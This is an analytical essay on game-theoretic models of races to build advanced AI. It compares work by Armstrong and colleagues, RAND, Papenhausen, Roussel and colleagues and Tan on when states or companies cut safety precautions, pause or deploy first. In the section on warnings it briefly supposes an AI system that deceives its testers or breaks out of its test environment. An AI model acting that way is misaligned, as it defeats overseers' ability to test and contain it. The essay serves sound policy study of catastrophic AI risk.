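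Modeling Cooperation also describes when the effect ends. If companies are already building the most capable system they can, they cannot turn extra safety into extra performance, so a safety improvement lowers the risk. In the table, this happens at an f of one third. This implies that safety research helps most when companies are reckless, because careful companies can still become less careful to gain performance.

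Modeling Cooperation treats the stronger claim, that true good news can make the race more dangerous, as an edge case that is possible in the model but very unlikely in practice, because it depends on restrictive assumptions about how the improvement works and how the winner is determined. The illustration also makes restrictive assumptions, one of which is the straight line from f to k. If the first precautions a team takes help more than later ones, teams are slower to give them up. With one such curve, which replaces s with 2s − s² in the formula for q, the probability of disaster still rises as f goes from 0 to 0.2, but much less, from 38 to 42 percent. Teams keep some precautions until f reaches 0.5. If the teams were wrong about f, the probability of disaster would be 53 percent.

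The cancellation of k is more robust. When f is 0, k cancels for any curve on which attainable control scales the whole benefit of precautions.

For policy, it matters which of the two quantities research changes. Making careful developers safer raises k, which lowers the risk in the illustration, whereas making careless developers safer raises f, and teams may use the added safety to go faster. Most real research probably does some of both.

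### Does luck change the answer?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves luck, and a team with more computers can pick the wrong approach. A small lead in resources or a slightly smaller safety budget therefore rarely settles who finishes first, so cutting corners on safety is less rewarding than in the model.

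Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this with a parameter called decisiveness (m), and the original model is the case where m is infinite. When m is 5, a lead of 0.2 gives a 73 percent chance of winning. For two teams without information, and with μ and e both at 1, their formula gives a probability of disaster of 42 percent when m is 10 and 31 percent when m is 5. When m is below about 2.4, both teams take full precautions.

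They see this pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the work was secret and heavily funded. The example fits, although publishing results is not quite the same as taking precautions, and the world war could also explain the change.

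Luck weakens the effects of belief but does not remove them. When f is 0, k still cancels out. When m is 5, raising f from 0 to 0.2 increases the probability of disaster from 31 to 45 percent, and teams drop their last precautions when f reaches about 0.41 rather than one third.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, which makes the race more dangerous. A losing team may still have tested a hazardous system. If the loser's precautions account for a quarter of overall safety, both teams in the original example, where the winner is certain, lower their precautions from 0.5 to 0.375. They do so because each benefits less from its own care and relies partly on the other's.

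### Does safety always cost speed?

Many precautions don't slow a team down, although the score c − s treats them all as if they did. An AI system that ignores its instructions is a bad product, so a company that fixes this improves both its safety and its sales. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point about frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems. It argues that their spending on safety is hard to separate from their spending on quality, and that fierce competition should push them to spend a good deal on preventing many kinds of accident. The exception is catastrophic risks, where the paper argues that companies neglect the research needed.

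This objection is right about a lot of safety work, but the extended model accounts for it. A team racing as fast as it can will still do any safety work that doesn't slow it down overall. That work is part of default control, and s covers only the remaining precautions, which do slow the team down. Someone who expects the market to solve most of the problem would therefore assign a high f, and the table shows how a high f affects the remaining precautions. If the market fixes everyday failures but not catastrophic ones, a developer could easily base its estimate of f on the everyday failures and be wrong about the catastrophic ones.

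Precautions may also slow laboratories less than people assume. In the calibration used in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a laboratory that halves the share of its computing power devoted to making AI more capable takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to get through the most dangerous period of development. The delay is short because the supply of chips keeps growing, so a slower laboratory reaches each stage with more of them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, μ is larger when precautions slow a team less. If full precautions reduce speed by half as much, μ doubles. In the two-team example, if f is 0, this lowers the probability of disaster from 50 percent to zero.

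### How bad is a disaster?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster has a payoff of 0, which looks far too mild for the end of civilisation. Roussel and colleagues distinguish their model from it by letting the harm from losing control exceed the value of winning. They argue that otherwise a disaster could be no worse than living under the rival's supremacy.

For the choice of precautions, the objection is weaker than it looks, because zero is only the bottom of the scale. What matters is how far a rival's victory lies below one's own, compared with how far a disaster does. With a prize W, a losing payoff L and a disaster cost D, enmity works out as

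e = (W − L)/(W + D)

A worse disaster therefore counts as lower enmity, and teams respond with more care. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove more generally that raising the average harm from a disaster never makes the race less safe. Arthur Compton's reported remark about the atomic bomb corresponds to an e of three in a million on this scale, and two teams who felt that way would take full precautions in almost any race.

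With a prize of 10, a losing payoff of 2 and a disaster cost of 20, e is about 0.27. Fear of disaster then leads two teams with a μ of 1 to take full precautions until f reaches about 0.47. At an f of 0.65, they take almost no precautions, and the probability of disaster is 34 percent.

At that point the missing option to stay out becomes a serious problem for the model. Winning is worth 10 with a probability of 66 percent and −20 with a probability of 34 percent, for an expected value of about −0.3. The teams still race because losing is worth −5.6, and the model allows only winning or losing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that when the number of firms in an industry exceeds a critical level, firms race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

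## Whether it pays to race at all

Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out the option of not racing. Suppose instead that two states can each race or pause. If both pause, nobody builds the system, and that outcome is worth 0. A controlled victory is worth the prize (W), a disaster is worth −D, and the losing payoff (L) is negative for a state that prefers the status quo to living under its rival.

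### Racing alone

When its rival pauses, a state that races is certain to build the system first. It then expects qW − (1 − q)D, while pausing would give it 0. Racing alone therefore pays when qW is greater than (1 − q)D, or

q > D/(W + D)

A state gains by racing alone only if the odds of control are better than the ratio of D to W. If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the odds must be better than 9 to 1, so q must exceed 0.9. If disaster is 99 times as bad, q must exceed 0.99. The losing payoff doesn't appear in the condition because a rival that has paused cannot win.

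This threshold comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the philosopher Papenhausen, where it appears as a 10 percent chance of disaster rather than a q of 0.9. Papenhausen thinks a ratio of 9 is conservative, since a disaster would end human control of the future and probably kill everyone, and finds 99 plausible. One reader replied that the prize could be as large as the disaster or larger, for instance to a leader who expects AI to save them from dying of old age. If W is twice D, the threshold falls to 0.33. Two leaders who both put q at 0.8 can therefore disagree about whether to race because they value the prize and the disaster differently.

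### Racing against a racer

If the rival is racing, a state that also races wins half the time and expects q(W + L)/2 − (1 − q)D. If it pauses, the rival wins for certain, and the state expects qL − (1 − q)D. The term (1 − q)D is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, as the disaster loss did in the RAND model. Racing is therefore better by q(W − L)/2, which is positive whenever W exceeds L and there is any chance of control, however large D is.

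The tables use a prize of 1, a disaster cost of 9 and a losing payoff of −1, and they list the row state's payoff first. Papenhausen likewise sets the loser's loss equal to the winner's gain, reasoning that each side would use its system to take from the other.

| q = 0.95 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| **Race** | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

| q = 0.88 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
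|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0, 0 | −1.96, −0.20 |
| **Race** | −0.20, −1.96 | −1.08, −1.08 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is 0.95 and a stag hunt when q is 0.88. The change comes almost entirely from greed, the gain from racing alone, which falls from 0.50 to −0.20. Fear, the loss from pausing while the other state races, falls only from 0.95 to 0.88.

Because the fear remains, a state just below the threshold must be very sure that its rival will pause before it pauses itself. With these payoffs, pausing is the better choice only if the state thinks the probability that its rival will pause is above qW/((1 − q)D). That probability is 81 percent when q is 0.88, 44 percent when q is 0.8 and 11 percent when q is 0.5. A mutual pause therefore becomes possible at the threshold, but q must be much lower for both sides to comfortably rely on one.

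Both states also have to be below the threshold for a mutual pause to hold without enforcement. Suppose one puts q at 0.95 and the other at 0.88, and each knows the other's estimate. The confident state races whatever its rival does. The doubtful state would pause if its rival did, but its best response to a racing rival is to race. Both expect to lose from the race and would prefer a joint pause, so even the confident state might sign a treaty, but it would comply only if the treaty were enforced.

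A state that is confident enough and doesn't much mind losing no longer faces a dilemma. If L is −0.5 instead of −1, then at any q above 0.97 the state prefers both sides racing to both pausing. This is deadlock, and such a state would gain nothing from a treaty.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who argue for racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, often without naming it. Papenhausen quotes a 2026 post by Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence can't serve as a model for AI. Ash says that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that for people who fear AGI, building it is the same act as firing it. A country that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheats. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%".

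Papenhausen answers that 50 percent is the right figure only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. That seems correct, and few people who worry about extinction would weigh the two equally. But Ash is right that there is no retaliation, which is why the fear remains in the table at every q above zero.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions that starting point. Developers say they are racing and act like it, but Grace doubts that going fast is clearly good for them, even selfishly.

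In 2024, Katzke and Futerman described the AI race as a stag hunt, which they called a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its cooperating rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that the other will. They conclude that verification doesn't have to be perfect, because the worse a race would be, the less trust an agreement needs.

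Their case rests on more than the risk of losing control. They also expect a race to provoke war, since a nuclear power that saw its deterrent about to become useless might attack the other side's data centres before the system was finished. They think even a controlled superintelligence could end democracy in the country that built it, by giving the few people who direct it power over everyone else. A government with a q of 1 could still prefer that nobody race if it accepted either point.

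Katzke and Futerman link W and q, which the threshold treats as separate. To give a decisive military advantage, a system must be far ahead of every army and every other AI system. Gradual progress is unlikely to produce such a lead, because rivals would see it coming and either catch up or interfere. So the advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability. Methods of control that worked before the leap may fail after it, and there would be little time to invent new ones. Someone who puts W very high because they expect such a leap should therefore put q lower than they would for slow progress.

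Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing makes sense. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts its chance of controlling it at 90 percent. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than losing control. Building then carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome, and holding back carries 20 percent, so a state that cares only about survival will build. It would hold back if it could get the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because such a project would need huge data centres that other countries could see, although they note that training spread over many smaller sites could change this.

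A secret project might not win, even if nobody notices it at first. In *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) assume that the other side eventually discovers the project and starts to race too. They give mutual restraint a value of 1, victory 1.5, and both defeat and disaster 0. With a q of 0.9, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheating state has at least a 74 percent chance of winning the race that follows. If it were sure to win, cheating would be worthwhile at any q above 0.67. Early detection can therefore preserve an agreement between quite confident states by lowering a cheating state's chance of winning.

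By the same arithmetic, cheating is never worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds one third. (Aarne and Petrie print a formula that would make the threshold two thirds, but one third follows from their own inequality.) Aarne and Petrie concede that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as equally bad as disaster, since states would presumably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat is less bad, cheating becomes more tempting, because a failed attempt leaves the cheater less badly off.

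### Slowing down instead of stopping

In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, neither country can stop the race. One of the two always builds AGI, and a country that shows restraint only develops it more slowly and carefully. Breaking an agreement to go slow therefore improves a country's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it the whole prize.

That gain is (½ − x)(W − L), where x is the chance that a slow country beats a fast one, W is the prize and L is the losing payoff. If W is 10, L is 2 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt once c, the expected harm from disaster, exceeds 1.6. For a disaster of size 20, this happens when the chance of disaster exceeds 8 percent.

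If the alternative to racing were a complete pause worth 0, a state facing the same prize and the same disaster would race alone until the chance of disaster reached 33 percent. So states confident enough of avoiding disaster to break a promise to stop may still be able to keep a promise to slow down. However, this comparison is biased towards slowing down, because the RAND model assumes that slow development adds no danger. If it does add some, c should include only the extra danger from haste.

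Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. With the same numbers and a c of 1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma with a gain from racing of 0.6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round and each country must choose one pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is stable as long as a restrained country earns at least 0.067 more per round than it would by racing alone. If countries can instead respond to each other, both can go slow until one speeds up, then race from then on. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat sustains restraint as long as mutual restraint earns more per round than mutual racing. In both cases, the incentive for restraint comes from earnings before AGI, so it weakens as AGI gets closer and is absent if developers earn more in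 those years by going fast, as many companies seem to believe.

### When a state that pauses can still win

Roussel and colleagues use the word "pause" for something between stopping and slowing down. A pausing state takes full precautions, and if both states pause, one of them still wins, safely. A racing state has an 85 percent chance of keeping control if it wins, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Each state's expected payoff is

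P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − a) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the state's own precautions and r is its rival's. C is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. The winner's advantage, a (their W), is how much worse a safe defeat is than a safe victory, so a = 1 means the winner takes everything. The chance of winning depends on the gap between the states' capabilities and on who races, and the parameter σ sets how much luck weakens both effects. With equal capabilities and σ = 0.1, a racing state beats a pausing one 82 percent of the time.

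If a is also 1, their formulas give two thresholds for C. Pausing becomes the best response to a pausing rival once C passes about 1.6, and to a racing rival once it passes about 8.9. Equal states can therefore be in any of three situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

- In Preemption, C is below 1.6 and both states race whatever the other does.
- In Trust, C is between 1.6 and 8.9 and each state wants to do what the other does, as in a stag hunt.
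- In Safe Harmony, C is above 8.9 and both states pause whatever the other does.

The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is more capable than the other. Suppose the leader is far enough ahead to win 95 percent of the time when both states make the same choice. It then pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and wants to survive. The other state can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 19 percent by racing while the leader pauses, and it does so unless C exceeds about 3.9.

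Safe Harmony is impossible in Papenhausen's model, except when control is hopeless. This result differs from that of Roussel and colleagues' model because the two treat a pause differently. In Papenhausen's model, a state that pauses closes its AI projects and cannot win, so pausing does nothing to protect it from a reckless rival. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pausing state still wins 18 percent of the time against an equal rival that races, and there is no disaster when it wins. This describes a careful project better than a moratorium, though their paper is about a moratorium.

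The thresholds are lower when winning matters less. If a is 0.7, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. They are also lower when luck plays a larger role, because racing then does less to secure victory. If σ is 0.2, they are about 0.8 and 2.2.

The effect of more dangerous racing is harder to read from the model. If a racing state has only a 50 percent chance of control, the thresholds become about 0 and 73, so states would readily keep a mutual pause but would almost never pause against a racing rival. This result is mostly due to speed rather than fear. In the model, precautions slow a state down, so a state that takes half of them is also much faster than one that takes 85 percent. A pausing state would beat the faster one less than 1 percent of the time, so its pause would protect nobody.

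Doubting its control doesn't make a state faster. If the chance of control falls to 0.5 but racing gives the same speed as before, the formulas give thresholds of about 0 and 0.7, so states would pause even against a racing rival unless they thought a disaster would be fairly mild. The threshold for pausing against a racer differs by a factor of about 100 between the two versions, whose only difference is whether the lower chance of control comes from a choice or a belief. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs out of their model but expect them to affect whether a moratorium is rational.

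### The case for racing, and what racing does to control

The best case for racing is consistent with AI being very dangerous. If the rival is going to race anyway, the danger will exist whatever one does, and one can only affect who wins. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that this is the likely situation. In the passage Papenhausen quotes, he expects that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good. Each would then be tempted to break any agreement and would know that the other was tempted too.

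The models give this argument a good deal of support. If a state's rival is racing, the size of the disaster does not affect whether the state should race too. One state that is confident it can control the system is enough to start a race between two, and a state slightly below the confidence threshold for racing must be about 80 percent sure that its rival will pause before it pauses itself. A state may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that it would control the system better than its rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* bases its model on a rival that will not wait.

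Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race against a rival who is certain to race no matter what. They argue that no real rival is certain to race, and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to do the same, both by threatening it and by suggesting that restraint is hopeless. In July 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models.

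Their other reply is about q itself. They borrow a picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as the systems it builds stay within the range of capability it knows how to handle. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a developer is about to leave that range. Such a test is useful only if the developer can stop after a bad result, and a developer who is racing can't. Racing also reduces the amount of safety work done at every level of capability. If it doubles the pace of progress, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it.

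If this is right, the disaster cost no longer cancels out, because joining a race makes disaster more likely. With the payoffs in the tables, if q is 0.9 when one state races, a second state does better to stay out if joining would push q below 0.8, even if it is certain that its rival will race. Papenhausen mentions that the losing side's system might also cause a disaster, which could lead to a similar result. If both systems get built and fail independently, a q of 0.9 falls to 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold. At any q below about 0.89, pausing would then be the best choice whatever the rival did.

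The precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model give a third way, with a less comfortable result. A state that races alone has no rival to beat, so it can take full precautions, and its q equals attainable control (k). Two racing states take fewer precautions. An illustrative example keeps the payoffs from the tables and sets default control (f) to 0.7, attainable control to 0.95 and the capability spread to 1, with neither state knowing who is more capable. This combination comes from none of these papers. If both states race, they drop all their precautions and q falls to 0.7. Under these assumptions, a state gets 0.5 for racing alone, 0 if both pause, −1.4 for pausing while the other races, and −2.7 if both race.

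Each state now wants to race only if the other doesn't. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. It can arise from ordinary assumptions once competition makes both sides careless. Abraham and colleagues dismiss it as unrealistic in an appendix, because in their model it could arise only from odd assumptions, such as a slow country being more likely to win. In chicken, a state gains by convincing its rival that it will race no matter what, so the belief that a joint race would be terrible can itself be a reason to start early and say so publicly.

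Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the danger less weight in their payoff tables than in their argument. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 to account for the danger, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower racing alone to 3, arguing that the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others because rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

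The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is still weakly dominant, because it ties with restraint against a restrained rival and does better against a racing one. This change comes from doubt about the prize, not doubt about control. The paper leaves out the risk that a country racing alone may also lose control. Including that risk would have lowered the payoff from racing alone below 3 and made the game a stag hunt. The paper warns readers not to put much weight on the particular numbers.

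### What a warning does

A warning about AI can change q, W and D at the same time, and the threshold shows how these effects combine. Suppose a state has a q of 0.95, a prize of 1 and a disaster loss of 9, and researchers then publish an alarming result.

| | q | W | D | Threshold | Value of racing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.95 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| It lowers q | 0.88 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
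| It lowers q and doubles W | 0.88 | 2 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| It lowers q and doubles W and D | 0.88 | 2 | 18 | 0.90 | −0.40 |

If the result only makes the state doubt its control, q falls below the threshold and the incentive to race alone disappears. If the result also convinces the state that the prize is twice as large, the threshold falls to 0.82 and the incentive becomes stronger than it was before the result, even though the state now thinks disaster is more than twice as likely. A much smaller increase in the prize would be enough to preserve the incentive, since at a q of 0.88 racing alone is worthwhile once W exceeds 1.23.

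Greater power should make a disaster worse as well as a victory better, and if W and D both double, the threshold goes back to 0.9. But for someone who already expects a disaster to kill everyone, D can hardly grow, while W can still rise if the system turns out to be more useful than they thought. Such a person is therefore the most likely to find racing more attractive after a warning about the system's power.

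The effect of a warning therefore depends on what it shows. Evidence that a system deceives its testers mostly lowers q, while evidence that it can find weaknesses in every major operating system mostly raises W and the loss a state fears if its rival wins the race. If a system breaks out of its test environment by finding such a weakness, that is evidence for both a lower q and a higher W, and a government could reasonably respond by racing or by holding back.

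## Racing a rival who will not wait

When a rival is already racing, the size of the disaster does not affect the choice between racing and pausing. David Tan, a finance researcher, builds a model on this effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. The model covers the end of a race, when two states could each deploy a system and the first to do so ends the game. Each state must decide whether to deploy now, expecting that the other will deploy if it doesn't.

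Economists usually expect danger to slow such decisions. If an investment is irreversible and may go wrong, it is better to wait until more is known. In some models of patent races, even competitors hold back together. But in those models a failed investment costs the investor only what it spent, whereas in Tan's model a failure ruins both sides.

### Two thresholds

The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Deploying costs the leader I. With probability π the system is aligned, and the follower gets a share S of the prize (W) while the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π there is a disaster, which costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

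Leader: (1 − S)πW − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπW − (1 − π)D

Here π does the work of believed controllability (q). As before, it equals 1 − e^(−λτ) after τ years of safety research.

A state deploys if it would rather lead than follow. When the two payoffs are set equal, the term (1 − π)D is on both sides and cancels, leaving (1 − 2S)πW = I. So the prize at which a state deploys to forestall its rival, the preemption threshold, is

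I/((1 − 2S)π)

Tan calls the disappearance of D the cancellation effect.

A state without a rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, which is worth 0. The disaster then stays in the calculation, and deploying pays only if the prize exceeds the survival threshold,

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

If the prize lies between the two thresholds, the race is in what Tan calls the suicide region. Deploying has a negative expected value there, but each state deploys anyway because following would be worse. The table assumes a deployment cost of 1, a disaster cost of 100 and a winner who takes everything (S = 0).

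| π | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Size of the suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 102 | 100 |

The size of the region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. (The paper subtracts them in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.) Doubling D to 200 also doubles the region at a π of 0.5, to 200, but leaves the preemption threshold at 2. The larger disaster makes the same deployment a worse gamble without making either state deploy sooner.

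Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, shows that the region exists if and only if D exceeds IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). If the winner takes everything (S = 0), any risk of disaster is enough. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize (S = 0.25) and π is 0.9, D must exceed 5.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where deterrence works because holding back avoids the disaster. A state that decides against a first strike keeps the peace, which is worth 0, so its threshold for striking has the same form as the survival threshold and rises with D.

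### What doubt about control does

A version of the argument for general readers, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares AGI to a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding. Nobody would build such a product for an ordinary market, but in a winner-takes-all race, according to the article, "the rational move is to ignore the risk". In the model, the developer can ignore D but not π, because the preemption threshold still depends on π. A developer that doubts its control (a low π) expects less from winning, so it needs a larger prize to make deployment worthwhile. If π is 0.01, the preemption threshold is 100.

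Still, doubt does little to delay a developer whose rival is about to deploy. Suppose the prize is 10 and the other numbers are as in the table. A developer without a rival would deploy only if π exceeded 0.92, which is close to the threshold for racing alone in the earlier models. With a rival about to deploy, a π above 0.1 is enough. If the speed of learning (λ) is 0.5 a year, π reaches 0.1 after 11 weeks and 0.92 after five years.

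Even the 0.1 threshold depends on I, the cost of deploying. By the time a system is ready, its developer may already have spent most of the money, leaving I close to zero. In that case, almost any chance of control justifies going first. The equations also assign the follower a payoff of zero if the leader's system is aligned, although Tan describes the follower as losing its sovereignty. If that counts as a loss, the preemption threshold is lower still.

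### The saviour premium

So far both states have had the same belief about both systems. If a developer's estimates for its own system (π_self) and its rival's (π_rival) differ, and the winner takes everything, it prefers leading to following by

π_self W − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is the saviour premium. If D is 100 and the two beliefs differ by 0.05, the premium is 5. Deploying costs 1, so the developer would go first even if its system were worthless. A gap of just over one percentage point would be enough for that, or just over a tenth of a point if D were 1,000.

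So the disaster cost affects the decision again, but now a larger cost makes deployment more attractive. A developer that greatly fears a disaster and trusts its own safety work slightly more than its rival's has a strong reason to hurry. A developer that trusts its rival's work more, with a π_self of 0.85 and a π_rival of 0.9, would let the rival go first unless the prize exceeded about 7.

Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for being at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to misaligned competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has described US-led AGI as a hedge against authoritarian alternatives. These examples only partly fit the formula. Altman's argument is largely about who would hold the power, which falls under enmity in the race models. Amodei's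 strategy, if it worked, would make rivals safer and so shrink the premium.

The premium also requires that deploying first stops the rival. In the model it always does, because the game ends there. A real system would have to be powerful enough to prevent anyone else from deploying later, so it could hardly be worthless in every sense. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their model that a state which loses the race may still build its own system. If it does, the state that deployed first has added its own risk to its rival's.

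Tan expects a limited disaster, or "warning shot", to do little to slow developers down, because a higher estimate of D cancels out or, if developers trust themselves more than their rivals, speeds them up. But an accident with an AI system would probably also change beliefs about control, and the effect would then depend on whose system failed. Suppose a developer has a π_self of 0.9 and a π_rival of 0.85. If an accident with the rival's system lowers π_rival to 0.6, the premium rises from 5 to 30. If the developer has the accident itself and its π_self falls to 0.6, the premium becomes −25, and it would rather let the rival go first. An accident that each side blames on the other's carelessness could therefore make both hurry.

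### The most optimistic developer

Developers can deploy AI prematurely even when they are neither competing nor selfish. Suppose five developers want only what is best for everyone, and each decides independently whether its control is good enough to deploy. None has good enough control, but each has a 10 percent chance of concluding that it does. The probability that at least one deploys is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With ten developers, it is about 65 percent.

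Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations of this kind, in which any member of a group can take a step that affects all of them. If each of N members independently has a probability p of wrongly judging the step to be good, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The most favourable judgement decides what happens, even if the group's average judgement is right. The winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the value of what is for sale for the same reason.

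Bostrom and colleagues take one of their historical examples from the atomic bomb. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. He assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and some of them may have made the same decision. When war broke out, he decided that a German bomb was a greater danger than speaking, and told his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit this disclosure with starting Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

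Tan presents the saviour premium as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the two differ. In the curse, the step is equally good or bad whoever takes it, and people disagree because some of them are mistaken. The saviour premium arises because each developer thinks it matters who deploys. But the two can reinforce each other. A developer that overestimates its own control is more likely to judge its system ready, and it also sees a larger premium in deploying first.

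The 41 percent figure assumes that the five developers err independently. Real AI developers use similar methods and read the same research, so they may well make the same mistakes. If they were always wrong together, the chance of a deployment would be only 10 percent, but no developer would object to it.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone in this position become more reluctant to act alone, for example by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it to be bad. Suppose that control has an even chance of being sufficient, and that each of the five developers judges this correctly nine times in ten. If one developer judges control sufficient and the other four judge it insufficient, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is insufficient. A developer that takes this into account will hold back even though its own tests look good. When developers can't compare notes,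 each can set a higher threshold for acting, which should rise with the number of others who could act.

This correction is harder to make in a race. If four competitors could deploy and have chosen not to, their restraint is strong evidence about whether the leader's system is safe, but their inaction is not evidence if they have nothing to deploy yet.

### When fear of disaster restrains

The disaster cost cancels because a developer expects the same loss from disaster whether it deploys or holds back. Suppose that holding back would spare it part of that loss, and let u be the fraction it would still suffer. If the winner takes everything, the threshold for deploying becomes

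(I + (1 − u)(1 − π)D)/π

This formula gives Tan's preemption threshold when u is 1 and Tan's survival threshold when u is 0, but the formula itself does not appear in Tan's paper. The table uses the same costs as before.

| Fraction of the loss that remains (u) | Threshold at π = 0.9 | Threshold at π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 52 |
| 0 | 12.2 | 102 |

For u to be 1, the rival must deploy regardless of what the developer does, waiting must not make the rival's deployment any safer, and a disaster must hurt a bystander as much as the state that caused it. If any of these conditions fails, fear of disaster restrains the developer, unless another condition changes in the opposite direction.

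The assumption about the rival's behaviour is the most doubtful. Tan treats acceleration by the opponent as the default once a race is under way, and expects little from voluntary agreements to pause because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But an agreement could still make the rival less likely to deploy, which lowers u. With a prize of 10, a developer with a π of 0.5 holds back if it sees more than an 8 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. With a π of 0.9, it needs a chance of more than 80 percent. Abraham and colleagues leave the rival's choice open in their model, and there the shared cost of disaster can make mutual restraint stable. (Races in which each side can see the other stop come later.)

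Waiting could also improve safety. Tan makes π grow with research time, but compares leading and following as if both happened at the same moment. Suppose the developer has done two years of safety research at a λ of 0.5, so that π is 0.63, and its rival needs another year to be ready. If the rival spends that year on safety research at the same speed, its system will have a π of 0.78. Holding back then reduces the expected loss from disaster by 14.5, and the threshold for deploying now rises from 1.6 to 24.5. If the rival instead spent the year catching up on capability, the developer would have no such reason to wait.

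Tan accepts a related point when discussing verification. If monitoring shows that a rival can't deploy for a long time, the leader can behave as if it had no rival and wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. Near the end of the race, the same monitoring becomes dangerous, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence.

The assumption that a disaster would hurt everyone equally is plausible for extinction but much less so for smaller accidents. If a system causes blackouts or a financial crash, the country that deployed it may suffer most. That country therefore has a reason to be careful, because it can spare itself some of the harm by waiting.

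### Liability and prize-sharing

The survival threshold is still too low for the two states together. A planner who cared about both would count the disaster twice, once for each state, and wait until the prize reached (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. With the numbers used here, this is 23.3 when π is 0.9 and 202 when π is 0.5. Tan proposes two ways to make competitors wait that long.

The first is a liability that only the state or company that deploys has to pay, so it doesn't cancel out. If a leader whose system turns out misaligned owes a further 2D, its preemption threshold rises to the planner's threshold. Tan admits that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, and considers the rule more useful for severe but survivable failures. A smaller liability raises the threshold by less. When π is 0.9, a liability of 10 raises it from 1.1 to 2.2.

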